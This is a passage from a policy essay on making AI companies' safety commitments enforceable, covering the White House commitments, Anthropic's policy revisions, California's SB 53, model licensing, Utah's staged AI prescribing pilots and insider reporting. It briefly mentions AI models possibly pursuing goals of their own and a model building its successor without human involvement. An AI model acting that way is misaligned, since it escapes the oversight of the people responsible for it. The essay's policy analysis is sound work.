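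Many AI commitments resemble the duty not to mislead the public. If a company neglects research on societal risks or keeps a dangerous finding from its competitors, no individual will know enough to complain. The drafter has to write the commitment so that a breach can be detected without a victim's complaint, which in practice means requiring a document by a set date.

### Whether reading a code is enough

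Vague wording would matter less if reading a code of ethics were enough to make people behave better. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. The study asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a new company. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what they would do in 11 situations, such as whether to take code home on a personal hard drive.

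The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 choices, for students or professionals, but the experiment was small and could have missed a moderate effect. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals given the code chose the first option, against 50% of the others, and even that gap was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison group was also told that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only the added effect of the code's text.

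McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no significant effect. The review *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several studies for the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. That view is too strong given the six positive results, but the evidence that codes work is much too weak to justify relying on one that nobody enforces.

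McNamara and colleagues also tested whether knowing about a real scandal made a difference. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software cheated emissions tests. None of them was willing to write similar software, while students who did not mention the scandal were more willing. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but it is plausible that developers find it easier to remember a company that paid billions than a list of principles.

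### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to establish whether companies had kept the eight commitments of 2023. They scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers first had to decide this by dividing the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the commitments' own words. They then searched what each company had itself published up to the end of 2024.

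Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. If two careful readers disagree about a quarter of the questions, a company accused of a breach would have many grounds to dispute the accusation.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that joined in September averaged 45%. Security of model weights had the lowest average of any commitment. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in their summary, where they count Palantir as scoring zero, and 23% in their results, where they give Palantir full marks. The overall average is about 53% either way.

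A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company might guard its weights very well but say little about how, to avoid helping thieves. The 17% is therefore almost no evidence of whether the weights are safe.

Companies averaged 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Zeros are more damning here because a reward scheme hardly works if nobody knows it exists, so a lack of public evidence is fairly good evidence of a breach.

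High scores need the same care. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty programme in its own account of its compliance without specifying that it covered AI systems, and the researchers gave the company no point for it.

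An earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues discuss, relied on what six of the first seven signatories told a journalist and found broadly similar results. Both checks mainly measured what companies chose to disclose. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would be enough, fit the company that makes them, and require disclosure, such as a report after six months on what the company did about each commitment. The fit was poor where the White House text applied a commitment to protect model weights to companies that mostly do not develop models, and nobody learns much from whether those companies kept it.

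### Rewriting one commitment

The seventh White House commitment includes the words "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which deal with harmful uses of a company's products. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection received the point.

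To make this testable, a drafter would first replace "companies" with one company and name the person there who has to act. "Empowering" is hard to test because it could mean anything from a larger budget to a veto. A veto over releases is easier to verify, since outsiders could always dispute whether a budget was adequate. The drafter could therefore require the head of trust and safety to approve each release in writing before it goes out, which also sets the deadline.

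The signed approval is the obvious evidence, but the company could still keep it in a drawer. The text should make the company hand it to an outside auditor, and treat a missing approval as a breach. Silence would then count against the company, instead of leaving the question open as it did for Wang and colleagues. Finally, the drafter has to stop the company from changing the rule on the day it gets in the way. With periods chosen only for illustration, the new commitment might read:

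> Before the company releases a new or substantially modified model, its head of trust and safety must approve the release in writing. The chief executive may overrule a refusal, but the company must publish the decision to overrule and the reasons for it within 14 days. The company must give the signed decisions to its outside auditor within 14 days of every release. A missing decision counts as a breach. The company must publish any change to this commitment 90 days before the change takes effect, and no change applies to a model already in testing.

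This version of the promise covers much less than the original. A company could appoint a deferential head of trust and safety, or leave the team with three employees, without breaking it. Enforcers may also spend their time on missing signatures, much as medical boards spend theirs on poor record-keeping. The best protection is to tie the paperwork to an important decision, such as whether to release a model.

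Some aims are too uncertain to write as promises that can be shown to be broken, and a company can reasonably publish them as aims. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", so readers at least know how much to rely on them.

### Promises that the company can rewrite

Anthropic's policy once required an evaluation of its models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days late. It could recognise this trivial delay only because the rule was precise. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that the shorter one led to rushed, poorer work. That may well be right, but Anthropic did not need any outsider's agreement to extend a deadline it had missed.

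The changes in 2026 were much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. As GovAI points out, a footnote had always allowed exceptions. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", but from the second version Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Someone who read only the main text would have expected Anthropic to pause in cases where the footnote allowed it to continue.

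Anthropic issued four more versions by 8 July, making five in less than five months. Some of the changes added outside checks, and others concerned the threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is the point at which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that progress speeds up dramatically.

| Date | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | The lower of two thresholds: a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic |
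| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| April 2026 | Clarified: AI capabilities must improve twice as fast; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | Clarified: not met if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes |

Under the old policy, crossing the lower threshold obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February the company wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed that threshold. Two weeks later it removed the threshold in a rewrite of the policy. Anthropic had presumably been working on the rewrite for some time, so the timing is weak evidence about its motives. Both the April changes, which Anthropic described as mostly clarifications, and the July clarifications made the threshold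 harder to reach, and outsiders had no say in either.

Anthropic still declared the threshold met under the new definition, in a securities filing of 10 November, "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The policy did not require a pause at that point. It required an outside review of the next risk report only if the published version left out information that a safety researcher would consider important for judging the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for a review. Anthropic nevertheless paused general releases on 30 November, as Eadicicco reported, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause.

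There is a good case for letting companies revise their policies. Anthropic argued in 2024 that tests written in advance may miss new risks. GovAI notes that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A rigid promise can therefore make a company less honest about its measurements. But Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that rewriting the policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

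Both points can be right, because the science mainly affects the tests. A company may need to replace an evaluation within a week, but it rarely has such an urgent need to change what happens when a model fails. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for it propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic then publishes the new text by the day it takes effect.

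A drafter could let the company change its tests freely and tighten its duties immediately, but require notice and outside approval before it loosens a duty. Companies will call some loosening "clarification", so notice and approval should also be required when it is unclear whether a change loosens a duty. If a company thinks an emergency justifies breaking its promise before a change is approved, it can do so openly and record the breach with its reasons, so that readers can still see what it had promised.

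### When a law makes the company's framework binding

California has gone furthest in making a developer's own words legally binding. Its SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin. The main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on catastrophic risk, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased weights.

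If the developer fails to follow its framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis. The maximum was $10 million before amendments, according to another California Legislature analysis. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

The law also requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the defined incidents involve actual harm, so many near misses would not count.

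New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act also build on company frameworks. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The AI Act sets legal duties, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. By signing the code, a developer of the most capable models agrees to write a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and submit a safety report on each of those models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

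| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as agreed in December 2025 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

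SB 53 specifies who must act and sets several deadlines, but the developer still writes most of the duty. The developer can also change the duty by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. This gives its lawyers a reason to remove anything specific. A developer can break a promise to test every model for help with biological weapons, but can hardly break one to "consider appropriate testing". The ten compulsory topics limit this, since a developer can't leave out its thresholds, but it can describe them loosely. To avoid the problem, a legislature would have to write some minimum duties itself.

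Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in a document outside their legal compliance frameworks. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks and describes the policy itself as voluntary. The law defines a framework broadly enough that California could argue the policy counts as one too, but Anthropic would presumably contest that.

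The ban on false statements may be more useful here, because it also covers statements outside the framework. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company could therefore break the law by publicly claiming to have followed its voluntary policy when it knew it had not, at least where the claim concerned catastrophic risk.

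Congress could still override the state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked federal bill that Anthropic drafted, and doubts it would have been better than no bill because it would have displaced so much state law.

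## Deciding whether to license developers, companies or models

A company that breaks California's SB 53 can pay the fine and keep training models, whereas a doctor who loses a licence has to stop practising. Several proposals would give AI regulators the power to withdraw licences too. They differ over whether to license individual engineers, the companies that employ them, or each new model.

A medical licence keeps unqualified people out of the work, and the regulator can take it away from those who get in. It may also help a doctor refuse an improper order, since an employer can't easily insist on something that would make the doctor lose the right to work. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and there is hardly any for the last one.

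### Whether licences protect patients

The best evidence that licensing saves lives comes from childbirth. American states and cities began to require licences for midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used those differences in timing to estimate that licensing cut maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Many midwives of the period had little formal training, so even a modest minimum standard could do a lot of good.

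Making an existing licence harder to get seems to help much less. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, compared the dental records of new Air Force recruits from states with strict and lenient rules for licensing dentists. Recruits from the strict states did not have better teeth, although dentists there charged more. A White House review, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found that stricter rules were associated with better quality in only two of 12 studies, while most studies of prices found increases of between 3% and 16%. Quality is harder to measure than price, which may explain part of the difference.

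AI has no licences, so on this evidence a first minimum standard might be worth more than the dentists' experience suggests. But frontier developers already compete for engineers who, unlike the untrained midwives of 1910, are highly trained. An exam would also test the wrong thing. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis et al., 2005) compared 235 disciplined doctors with 469 similar graduates of the same schools. The disciplined doctors had about three times the odds of having behaved unprofessionally as students, such as by being persistently irresponsible. Poor grades and low admission scores were much weaker predictors of discipline. The most important AI commitments concern what a company does with a worrying test result, and an exam on machine learning would not show how anyone will behave then.

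Entry rules can do harm besides raising prices. In the early twentieth century, American medical schools had to meet tougher standards, partly because licensing boards stopped recognising graduates of weak schools. Many schools closed, including five of the seven Black medical schools. Some of the closed schools were very bad, but the standards also shut out people whom the remaining schools mostly refused to admit.

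Until recently, most doctors who got a licence kept it for life unless somebody complained. Britain changed this in December 2012 by introducing revalidation, after the Shipman Inquiry criticised an earlier plan for it. Each doctor now has a yearly appraisal that draws on feedback from colleagues and patients. Roughly every five years a senior doctor, the "responsible officer", recommends whether the GMC should renew the licence. Responsible officers recommend renewal in most cases, defer most of the others, and report very few doctors for failing to take part.

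*Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* (2018), which the GMC commissioned from a research group called UMbRELLA, found that revalidation had made yearly appraisal routine, but that doctors were divided over whether it improved their work. *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?* (Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues, 2019) found that senior hospital doctors in England became more likely to leave as revalidation came in. There was no good evidence that those who left had been the worse doctors, and some may have retired a little early to avoid the paperwork.

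Nobody has shown that revalidation makes patients safer, and it would be hard to show because nearly all British doctors started it at about the same time. Its clearest achievement is that every doctor must now produce evidence on a schedule, even if nobody has complained. AI regulators need the same regular checks, but revalidation's five-year interval is far too long for AI. A developer would have to renew its permission with each major model.

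### Refusing an employer

*The social dilemma in AI development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) centres its case on the third effect of a licence. It describes an engineer who finds that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing the tool would make it perform worse, and management may ignore the engineer or threaten to find a replacement. The engineer then has to choose between keeping the job and doing what is best for everyone. If every engineer refused such work, no employer could get it done, but an engineer who refuses alone just loses the job.

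Strümke and colleagues want a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium-risk or high-risk AI, national registers of developers, and loss of the licence for unethical conduct. An employer would then gain little by replacing an engineer who refused to do unethical work, because the next licensed engineer would be bound by the same code. They add that companies face a similar dilemma, since a company that slows down for ethical reasons may lose to its competitors. They think licensing developers would solve this problem too, because no company could find staff for unethical work.

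The argument depends on the claim that doctors can refuse unethical work without fear of repercussions. Strümke and colleagues offer no data for this, although they concede that medicine's system isn't foolproof. Their evidence that engineers face the dilemma is also informal. They say developers have often approached them at conferences with such worries.

Executions provide rare examples of what happens when doctors do refuse. In February 2006, California arranged for two anaesthesiologists to monitor the execution of Michael Morales because a federal judge had doubts about the drugs. They withdrew on ethical grounds when they learned they might have to intervene, and the state postponed the execution. A year later, North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took an active part in executions. The prison department sued, and in 2009 the state's supreme court ruled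 that the board could not discipline doctors for this, because state law required a doctor to be present.

In the first case, a professional norm was enough to stop a state government. But the anaesthesiologists had other work to go back to, and an engineer who defies an employer may not have any. The North Carolina case is more discouraging because it shows that a licence protects refusal only as far as the law lets the licensing body act. If Congress ordered a developer to build something, an engineers' board could do little about it.

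Engineers at frontier companies seem to disagree with their employers about serious matters. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Those employees can argue or resign, but most can't stop a training run.

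### Whether AI development can become a profession

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes the standard case against copying medicine. At the time, at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and many resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, justice, avoiding harm and doing good. Mittelstadt argues that agreement on principles will achieve less in AI than in medicine because AI development differs from medicine in four ways.

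Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe each patient a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI engineers have no equivalent of a patient, and their companies' main duties are to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals led to specific rules. In the Tuskegee study, for example, researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI engineers come from many fields and share no such tradition.

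The third difference is that medicine has tested ways of turning a principle into a decision, such as ethics committees and precedents. "Fairness" in an AI system has several incompatible meanings, and developers choose whichever they like. Finally, a doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose a licence, but a software engineer expelled by a professional body can keep working.

Mittelstadt is right that AI developers lack medicine's shared aim, and no statute will easily change that. But Mittelstadt's picture of medicine is too flattering. Doctors had a code and a shared aim throughout the decades when American medical boards disciplined hardly anyone. If medicine achieved so little with all four advantages, a shared aim and a long tradition can't be what makes enforcement work. The fourth difference, accountability, matters most, and governments can create it, as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act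 have started to do.

The four differences are an argument against relying on principles, not against licences. Mittelstadt recommends licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting perhaps with those who build facial recognition for the police, and finds it odd that societies license doctors but not the people who build systems to replace them. Mittelstadt also warns that professional codes direct attention to unethical individuals and away from companies whose business is the problem. This warning is in tension with the recommendation, because licensing engineers is much less useful if bad decisions come from the company than if they are the engineers' own.

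Chinmayi Sharma, an American law professor, accepts that companies cause the problem and wants to license engineers for that reason. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma argues that engineers either don't know how to build better systems or are told not to. Sharma would require a licence to build commercial AI products, have engineers write technical standards for each field, and let the profession police itself. This would move control over design from companies to people with a duty to the public.

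This proposal answers Mittelstadt's point about history, because medicine had to build its professional standards too. It is also attractive because engineers see problems before a product exists, while courts and regulators usually see them afterwards. Self-policing is its weakest part, since American medical boards were lenient for decades and there is little reason to expect a new board of engineers to be strict from the start.

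A licence also has to be compulsory to have any effect. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes licensing exams for American engineers, introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013. Hardly any software job required the licence, and 81 people had taken the exam by the time the council announced that it would drop it after April 2019.

Even if licences were compulsory, a licensing board would struggle to assign responsibility, because hundreds of people may work on one frontier model. One team filters the data, another runs the training and a third tests the result, and often nobody understands the whole system. Mittelstadt points out that a failure can rarely be traced to one person. A surgeon's patient, by contrast, can at least name the surgeon. A board that licensed engineers would probably discipline junior staff for documented mistakes, while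 the executive who decided to release the model might not need a licence, because executives may not write code.

AI systems are also taking over some of the engineering. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that AI companies have for years used models to write code and improve efficiency, and that a future model might build its successor without any human involvement. A licensed engineer can refuse a task, but the refusal has little effect if a model can do the same work.

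### Licensing the company

The company controls the budget, the training run and the release, so licensing the company affects the people who make those decisions. Company licences are also practical to administer, because there are few enough frontier developers for the regulator to know each one well. The regulator could require each company to keep its model weights secure at all times, not only when it releases a model.

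The small number of companies is also the main problem with licensing them. A board that suspends one surgeon inconveniences that surgeon's patients, who can usually find another. A regulator that withdrew the licence of a company whose models run inside hospitals, banks and government offices would disrupt all of them, and the company would publicise the harm. Medical boards have been reluctant to act even against individual doctors, who have far less power than such a company. If revocation were the regulator's only sanction, a company would therefore probably keep its licence whatever it did.

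A company licence would be more usable if it came with conditions. A company could need a general licence and a separate permission for each model, just as a surgeon needs both a licence and hospital privileges. A regulator could then block the release of one new model without affecting the products that customers already depend on.

### Approving models in stages

Utah has tried something close to this with medical AI. Since 2024, its Office of AI Policy has been able to adjust the rules for a particular product for a limited, supervised period. The office must agree on the terms with the agency that regulates the product's industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

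In October 2026 Utah let Nolla Health's AI system write initial prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts one year and covers only topical treatments, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. According to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, review decisions for the next 400 patients afterwards, and then check a weekly sample.

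Other Utah pilots set similar stages for renewing prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Two of them have published numbers.

| Pilot | First stage | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | Physician approves each one for 100 patients | Review afterwards up to the 500th, then a weekly sample |
| Legion, renewals of psychiatric drugs | Physician reviews 250 requests first; over 98% agreement needed | Review of the next 1,000 afterwards, with over 99% agreement; then monthly samples |
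| Doctronic, renewals for chronic conditions | Physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug | Sample of about 10% |

The figures for Legion come from the Utah Department of Commerce, and those for Doctronic from the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Legion's pass marks are the most useful feature because everyone knows in advance what would stop the pilot from moving to its next stage. The AI can disagree with the physician at most four times in the first 250 requests and at most nine times in the next 1,000.

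A tired physician may approve whatever the screen suggests, so a physician's agreement doesn't guarantee that the AI is right. The number of cases also limits what a pilot can detect. If an AI makes no serious mistakes in 100 independent cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 cases without a serious mistake, the upper limit is about 0.6%. This is tolerable for acne cream, particularly as the state can stop the pilot. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon would need a much lower failure rate, because one failure in a million uses could be too many and reviewing it afterwards would not undo the harm.

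Staged approval for frontier models would therefore have to begin earlier. The regulator would need to see the results of deliberate attacks on the model before staff used it widely inside the company. It would then allow limited internal use, then release to a small group of customers, then general release. Each stage would test for failures that reviewers can still contain. A substantial change to the model should send it back a stage, because otherwise a company could get approval for one system and sell another.

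Utah also offers an example of a regulator rejecting professionals' objections. Doctronic's pilot had been running since January 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging its immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), argued that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and that the AI could not start new treatments or handle controlled substances. It also noted that the board's role was advisory, and suggested that the members had sidestepped the law on open meetings by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

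The state probably had the better case at that stage. According to Hooper Lundy, the incidents reported so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But the Office of AI Policy has a mandate to foster innovation as well as to protect the public, so a failed pilot would embarrass it. The doctors had an interest too, since Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal that might otherwise need an appointment. The state had wisely kept the power to cancel the pilot and required monthly reports, but a body with no stake in either outcome would be a better judge of those reports.

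### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 in effect proposes licensing models, although Amodei doesn't call it that. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out the proposal's five parts. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would then test the model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release. Every frontier company would also have to admit embedded evaluators.

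The last two parts concern speed. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Legislation would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry. Amodei argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

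Amodei's proposal goes well beyond a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, which proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Amodei would also leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and would not let compliance protect a company from lawsuits, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

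David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself. VandeHei and Allen quote the reasoning that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of testing, but the many small companies that adapt models for particular customers cannot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly distrusts Amodei because Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for slowing it.

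Medicine's history makes the suspicion reasonable. Doctors used licensing to limit competition, and studies of prices suggest that patients paid more as a result. New licensing laws also often exempted doctors already in practice, so the laws placed little burden on them. But Amodei's plan has no such exemption. Anthropic would have to submit every new model, and the waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because it has the best model to hold back. The fifth part of the plan is more suspicious, since a limit on the whole industry's pace could keep today's leaders in front.

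Sacks's point about fixed costs is strongest where a law covers too many companies. In October, he objected that a draft bill written by Anthropic would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. In the same post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". Much of the dispute is therefore about where to set the threshold. A fixed computing threshold will cover smaller and smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, so a legislature should raise it regularly or combine it with a minimum revenue, as California does. However, a high threshold exempts small models that people can download and strip of safeguards, a risk that VandeHei and Allen say safety advocates have long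 raised.

Doctors were also lenient with one another, a second form of capture that Sacks's criticism leaves out. Such leniency seems the greater danger for AI. An agency that depends on a few companies for information and expert staff may approve whatever they submit, and the public would then have the drawbacks of licensing without the protection.

Lifland, who works on AI forecasting and policy, makes the opposite objection, that the plan is too weak. The AI Futures Project estimates from its modelling, with great uncertainty, that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland also doubts that a well-defined process could avoid contested decisions to block a model, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough. Even so, Lifland would rather the government made the decision than the company. Medical boards also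 revoke licences on disputed expert evidence, and a system that waited for undisputed evidence would hardly ever act.

Any of these options would require legislation from Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.

### Matching the licence to the promise

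Requiring approval for each model is a suitable way to enforce promises to test models and hold back those that exceed a threshold, because the danger varies between models and the regulator can refuse permission before anyone is hurt. The approval should also cover internal use, since a model can be stolen or misused before its release.

A company licence suits duties that continue between releases, such as protecting weights, reporting incidents and following a published framework. It should carry conditions that the regulator can tighten one at a time, so that suspending the whole company is a last resort.

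A general licence for individual engineers would cost a lot and reach few of the decisions that matter. However, a small number of people do control something specific, namely the officer who approves a release and the outside testers whose results that officer relies on. Licensing them would give the regulator a named person to hold responsible for a false statement. It would also strengthen the head of trust and safety in the model commitment drafted earlier, because a chief executive could not get around a refusal by appointing someone more obliging. The replacement would also risk losing their licence by signing.

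Some promises, such as the White House commitment to help with problems like cancer, are too vague for any licence to depend on them.

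## Getting insiders to report breaches

A regulator that can block a model still has to find out that something is wrong with it, and the people who find out first usually work for the developer. Medicine has the same problem. An anaesthetist who works with a surgeon on hundreds of operations is more likely than any one patient to notice alcohol on the surgeon's breath. The AMA's code therefore requires doctors to report colleagues who are unfit to practise, and many American states make this a legal duty when the cause is drink, drugs or illness.

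### What doctors do about a dangerous colleague

DesRoches, Rao and colleagues (2010), in *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*, asked American doctors whether they had reported impaired or incompetent colleagues. In 2009 they sent a questionnaire, with $20 enclosed, to 500 randomly chosen doctors in each of seven specialties. Of the 2,938 who were eligible, 1,891 replied.

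About 17% of the doctors surveyed (309) had direct personal knowledge, from the previous three years, of an impaired or incompetent doctor in their own hospital, group or practice. Of these, 67% had reported the most recent case.

The 67% figure is probably too high. People don't like admitting to a failure, even in a survey. Telling the hospital also counted as a report, so some of these cases will never have reached a medical board. On the other hand, nobody checked whether the colleagues were incompetent, and some may only have disagreed with the respondent about a treatment.

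The survey also asked all 309 doctors whether they had kept quiet for particular reasons at any time in those three years. The most common reason was the belief that someone else was taking care of the problem (19%), followed by the belief that nothing would happen (15%) and fear of retribution (12%). Ten percent had thought it was not their responsibility, and 9% had thought the colleague would be punished too harshly. These percentages are of all 309, including those who did report, so they would be higher among the doctors who stayed silent.

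Whistleblower protection laws deal mainly with retaliation. On these figures, fear of retaliation is only the third most common reason for silence, although some respondents may have found it easier to say that someone else was handling the problem than to admit they were afraid. The belief that nothing would come of a report is often reasonable, as the nurse who reported Farid Fata in Michigan found.

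Doctors in a weaker position were less likely to report colleagues. In hospitals, 76% of doctors who knew of a dangerous colleague had reported the latest case, compared with 44% in practices of one or two doctors, who may depend on the same colleagues for referrals. The figure was 45% for graduates of foreign medical schools and 73% for graduates of American ones. An AI engineer whose visa depends on their employer is presumably in a similar position.

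An earlier survey by Eric Campbell and colleagues, published in 2007, found a similar gap between what doctors say and what they do. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *In the Literature*, 96% of its 1,662 respondents agreed that doctors should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, but 45% of those who knew of such a colleague had failed to report one at least once. DesRoches and colleagues found only 64% agreement five years later, mostly because they counted only doctors who "completely" agreed. The two surveys' figures for failing to report aren't directly comparable either, because Campbell's covers any lapse and DesRoches's only the latest case.

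Two of the 2007 survey's researchers drew different lessons from it, according to KFF Health News' *Physicians Often Do Not Follow Professional Standards, Study Finds*. Campbell thought it raised serious questions about whether the profession could regulate itself. David Blumenthal replied that even a "monstrous" regulatory apparatus would not solve the problem if doctors themselves did not step up. Blumenthal is right that a regulator of any size depends on insiders like the anaesthetist who smelled the alcohol to report what they notice, but that is a reason to make reporting easier rather than leave it to conscience.

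### Australia's duty to report

Australia has tried harder than most countries to turn the ethical duty to report colleagues into a legal one. New South Wales made reporting mandatory in 2008, after scandals involving two doctors (Goiran, Kay and colleagues, 2014, *Mandatory reporting of health professionals*). A national scheme followed in 2010.

*Mandatory reports of concerns about the health, performance and conduct of health practitioners* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2014) describes Australia's mandatory reporting law. Health practitioners, their employers and their teachers must tell the regulator if they form a "reasonable belief" that a practitioner has practised while intoxicated, committed sexual misconduct at work, put the public at risk of substantial harm because of an impairment, or put the public at risk of harm by departing significantly from accepted standards. Anyone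 who reports in good faith is protected from civil and criminal liability, including for defamation. The regulator can take action against practitioners who fail to report, and can notify the health minister about employers who fail to.

Under the law, a practitioner need not report if they reasonably believe that the regulator already knows. This usefully rules out the most common excuse in the American survey, because believing that someone else is dealing with the problem isn't enough.

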